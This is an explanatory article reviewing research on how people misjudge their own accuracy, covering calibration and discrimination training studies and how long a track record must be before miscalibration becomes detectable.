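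It is less clear that the managers' mistake hurt their performance. In the following two quarters, overconfident managers did no worse overall than the rest. They tended to make higher profits but get lower ratings for customer service, and they hired fewer assistant managers than the firm recommended. In a separate exercise, they were more willing to pay to choose which of two equally hard puzzles a worker should attempt. Heidhues and colleagues would expect people who overrate themselves and underrate those around them to be reluctant to delegate in this way. They would also expect this reluctance to lower results, but the overconfident managers' overall results were no lower than the others'. Because this comparison is between different managers, we can't tell from it how well the overconfident ones would have done with an accurate view of themselves.

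## What improves self-assessment

Regular feedback does not always correct people's self-assessments. The store managers learned their rank every quarter, and many still overrated themselves. Weather forecasters also get regular feedback, and they do much better. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities.

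Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, name racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated groups, and note that all these groups soon learn how their judgements turned out. That suggests feedback helps but doesn't prove it, because forecasters also have good instruments, and bridge players who keep misjudging hands may give up the game. Experiments that test people before and after training provide better evidence, but they have to measure bias and discrimination separately, since training may change only one of them.

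### Feedback on calibration

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. Calibration improved, and almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

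Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported, as Student A could by writing 70 for every 90. Such adjustments would not improve discrimination. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, report that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had no effect on discrimination. Similar training also had no effect on discrimination in Benson and Önkal's study of football predictions. They also tried giving people feedback on their discrimination, but this produced no improvement.

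Stone and Opel compared feedback with teaching. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students saw their own calibration curve and got a few minutes of advice, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 more. The table shows the share of right answers and the bias, in points, before and after.

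| Group | Hard slides, share right | Hard slides, bias | Easy slides, share right | Easy slides, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration feedback** | 56% → 58% | +19 → +11 | 73% → 75% | +4 → −2 |
| **Art lecture** | 57% → 71% | +18 → +18 | 74% → 81% | +4 → +11 |
| **Neither** | 58% → 60% | +19 → +17 | 75% → 79% | +5 → +2 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides much more than a second attempt alone did. The lecture taught students a good deal about art but raised their confidence more than their accuracy. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by 7 points and confidence by 14.

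Stone and Opel conclude that the lecture improved discrimination, and that people need separate training for discrimination and calibration. But they measured how well students' probabilities separated later works from earlier ones, not how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Getting more answers right is enough to raise their measure. On the hard slides, accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent, which should have raised the measure by about 0.04, and it rose by 0.038. The lecture clearly improved performance, but there is little sign that students got better at knowing which of their answers were wrong.

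### Better judgement or just less confidence

Learning to report lower confidence helps only people who were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel's study shows what can happen to the others. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. In the course, the analysts took six practice tests with feedback and learned techniques for setting their confidence. One technique was to imagine choosing between $1,000 if their answer was right and a spin of a wheel that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less confident than they said. Another was to assume their answer was wrong and try to explain why.

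Before and after the course, the analysts answered true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities, and gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained a city's population. At first their ranges were much too narrow, but they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions, getting 80 per cent right. After the course, they were much less overconfident about the ranges (an effect of 1.17 standard deviations) but more underconfident on the true-or-false questions (0.37). They got 76 per cent of those questions right this time, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

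Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. That seems right, since a better sense of their own accuracy should have raised their confidence on the true-or-false questions. They add that the analysts who improved most on one task were not those who improved most on the other. This is weaker evidence, because each test had only 20 questions. Luck would typically move an analyst's measured bias on the true-or-false test by about 9 points, enough to hide a moderate correlation between the two improvements. Most analysts took the second test within five days of the course, so the study can't establish how long either change lasted.

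Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. A course that lowers analysts' confidence could therefore make their forecasts less informative.

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probabilities of political events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Kelly and Mandel cite Mellers and colleagues (2014) and Moore and colleagues (2017) as evidence that feedback can improve calibration in this setting too. In the 2017 study, the improvement came from lower overconfidence. But the training combined feedback with other instruction, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

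### Training in perception

If people get better at a task during training, it is hard to tell whether they also got better at judging themselves. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by adjusting the difficulty to keep people at about 75 per cent correct. Over eight sessions, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Of these people, 29 earned points according to the Brier score of their ratings, and the other 32 earned points for coping with harder images.

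The first group's calibration scores improved by about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual changes, and the improvement carried over to a memory test they had not trained on. Their M-ratios also rose, by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether that rise carried over to memory.

The calibration scores could have improved without any gain in self-knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues scored a rating of 1 as 0 per cent confidence, 2 as 33 per cent, 3 as 67 and 4 as 100. Since even a guess between two images has a 50 per cent chance of being right, 1 and 2 were hardly ever the best ratings to give. Someone who was right 75 per cent of the time and always answered 2 would have a Brier score of 0.36, and could improve it to 0.19 by always answering 3. People's confidence did rise in the first session, and a habit of using higher numbers would carry over to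 a memory test as easily as better self-knowledge would. Fleming, one of the researchers, accepts something close to this in his later review, citing work by Rouy and colleagues (2022) suggesting that the incentives mainly changed how people reported their confidence.

The higher M-ratios more likely reflect better discrimination than a new reporting habit. They rose gradually over the eight sessions, and when Carpenter and colleagues simulated people who only gave higher ratings, the ratio fell. This is the best evidence here that training can improve discrimination, though it comes from 29 people who had each made more than 2,000 practice judgements. Practice at the task alone is probably not enough. *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* (2016) reports that people became more accurate and more confident as they practised, but their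 confidence tracked their accuracy no better than before.

Improving self-assessment on one task may partly improve it on others. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that people with high M-ratios on one task tend to have high M-ratios on others, but much of the variation is specific to each task.

Feedback may also fail when a person's low confidence doesn't come from a mistaken belief about accuracy. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026), people were less confident when they chose on behalf of a group, although they chose just as accurately. The researchers then gave 108 new participants feedback after every choice and a summary after every ten, which showed them that they did about equally well whether or not they were choosing for the group. These participants were still less confident when choosing for the group.

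### Predicting a score and checking it

People can learn from feedback much faster when they only need to estimate one overall number. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had 164 people do a memory task in which they dragged circles to different sides of a box. During five practice rounds, half predicted what share they would get right, then saw their result and whether they had over- or underestimated. The others practised without predictions or feedback. Everyone then predicted their performance for the rest of the experiment. The average error was 16 points with the training and 26 without, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 416 people, predicting without feedback did not help.

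The training also changed what people did. In the main task, they could earn 10 points for each circle they remembered unaided, or fewer points for each one they got right with reminders. Someone who remembers 60 per cent of the circles, and gets them all right with reminders, should use reminders whenever they earn more than 6 points a circle. Most people used them too readily. On average, the lowest reward for which people would use reminders was 1.6 points too low without training and 0.8 points too low with it (an effect of 0.35 standard deviations).

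An earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert had improved people's predictions without changing their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert's results may differ because they paid a bonus to the top half of scorers, but they also used a more sensitive measure of people's choices. The untrained group's predictions also improved with experience. By the end of the main task, their average error had fallen to 16 points, about the same as the trained group's at the start.

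*The Illusion of Knowing in College* (Pilotti, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewing past predictions helps students judge their own performance, in a study of 685 women at a Saudi university. In randomly chosen classes, students predicted their midterm and course grades during the term, got their predictions back, and thought about why they had been wrong. Just before the final test, they overestimated their scores by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 4.7 points in the other classes. They also scored about 4 points (0.3 standard deviations) higher.

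The students who practised overestimated their scores by less only because they scored higher. They predicted about 89 and scored 87, while the others predicted 87 and scored 83. The exercise may have led them to study harder or better, which is arguably more useful than an accurate forecast, although their course grades were less than a point above the others'. Other studies of classroom feedback have had mixed results. Kelly and Mandel cite Callender and colleagues (2016) as evidence that telling students their results improves calibration, and Foster and colleagues (2017) as an exception.

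Other classroom methods, such as writing keywords after a delay or testing oneself before judging, change the cues that students judge from. These methods can improve discrimination. A total score can't, because it doesn't show students which topics went badly. Looking for reasons an answer might be wrong also adds cues, but Kelly and Mandel note that a related technique, considering alternatives to one's best guess, has had little support.

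### How long a record has to be

Suppose someone is right 65 per cent of the time when they say 80. To find this out, they need enough judgements at that level for the 15-point gap to stand out from luck. Over *n* independent judgements, the standard error of the share right, which is the typical size of its error due to luck, is √(0.65 × 0.35/*n*). The gap equals two standard errors when

*n* = 0.65 × 0.35 × (2/0.15)² ≈ 40.

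The number depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| True share right when a person says 80% | Judgements needed at that level |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 11 |
| **65%** | 40 |
| **70%** | 84 |
| **75%** | 300 |

Even 40 answers is on the low side, because luck will make the gap look smaller than it is about half the time. A person needs about 80 to have a four-in-five chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors. Checking six levels of confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, takes six times as many answers if they are spread evenly. At 40 a level that is 240, slightly more than the 200 in one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions. Two hundred answers are enough to reveal large errors but not small ones, which may be why people learned so much from the first session and so little from the rest.

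Even a moderately long record can leave a person's calibration uncertain. *Takeaways from calibration training*, an online post, reports that its author was right on 75 per cent of 63 answers given at 80 per cent confidence, and on 56 per cent of 101 answers given at 60 per cent. Both figures are within about one standard error of perfect calibration, but the first is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 84 per cent.

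A person can start correcting their confidence before the gap between it and their accuracy reaches two standard errors. Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right 65 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time. If they then get six of ten such answers right, the lower rate becomes 2.7 times as likely as the higher one, and Roush's rule of averaging over the possibilities gives a corrected confidence of 69 per cent. This correction depends heavily on their starting assumptions, so they should keep revising it as the record grows.

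All these figures assume that the judgements are independent. If 40 answers come from four textbooks, ten from each, and the correctness of answers from the same book has a correlation of 0.2, the 40 answers provide only about as much information as 14 independent ones. The problem is worse for a person who never learns the outcomes. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent person in that position expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

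### Rare decisions and beliefs about ability

A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain once a week will have 40 such forecasts in nine months. A manager who hires four people a year, and is 80 per cent sure of each, will need ten years to make 40 such predictions. She also has to wait to see how each one performs, and she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. Over ten years, both the job and her judgement may change.

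She could practise on general-knowledge questions, but there is little reason to think the corrections she learned would suit hiring. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training did not carry over to every task, and Kelly and Mandel's analysts lowered their confidence where they should have raised it. She would probably do better to forecast nearer events in the same line of work, such as whether a new employee will finish a first project on time. She could also use other people's records. If managers at her firm are right on 60 per cent of the hires they feel 80 per cent sure of, that figure is a better starting point than her own last five cases, unless she has good reason to think she is different.

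Beliefs about a whole ability are harder still to check. Comparing an exam forecast with the score tells a student more than a single right or wrong answer, because it shows how large the error was. But if a student's forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 10 points, an average overestimate of 5 points reaches two standard errors only after 16 exams. Ngai and Gilbert's participants could correct their estimates in five rounds because each round was short and the task stayed the same.

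Fleming describes a proposal in which people use their general belief about their ability as a starting point for judging how confident to be in each answer, then use that confidence to revise the general belief. If so, an inflated belief will partly reinforce itself when people have no results to check it against.

Selective memory can then distort what people learn from the few results they get, as it may have for the store managers. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time when they feel 80 per cent sure, but forgets half of their mistakes, will remember being right 79 per cent of the time and think their confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. More experience won't correct this if they keep forgetting mistakes at the same rate. They need to write down each estimate before the result is known, and the result as soon as it arrives.
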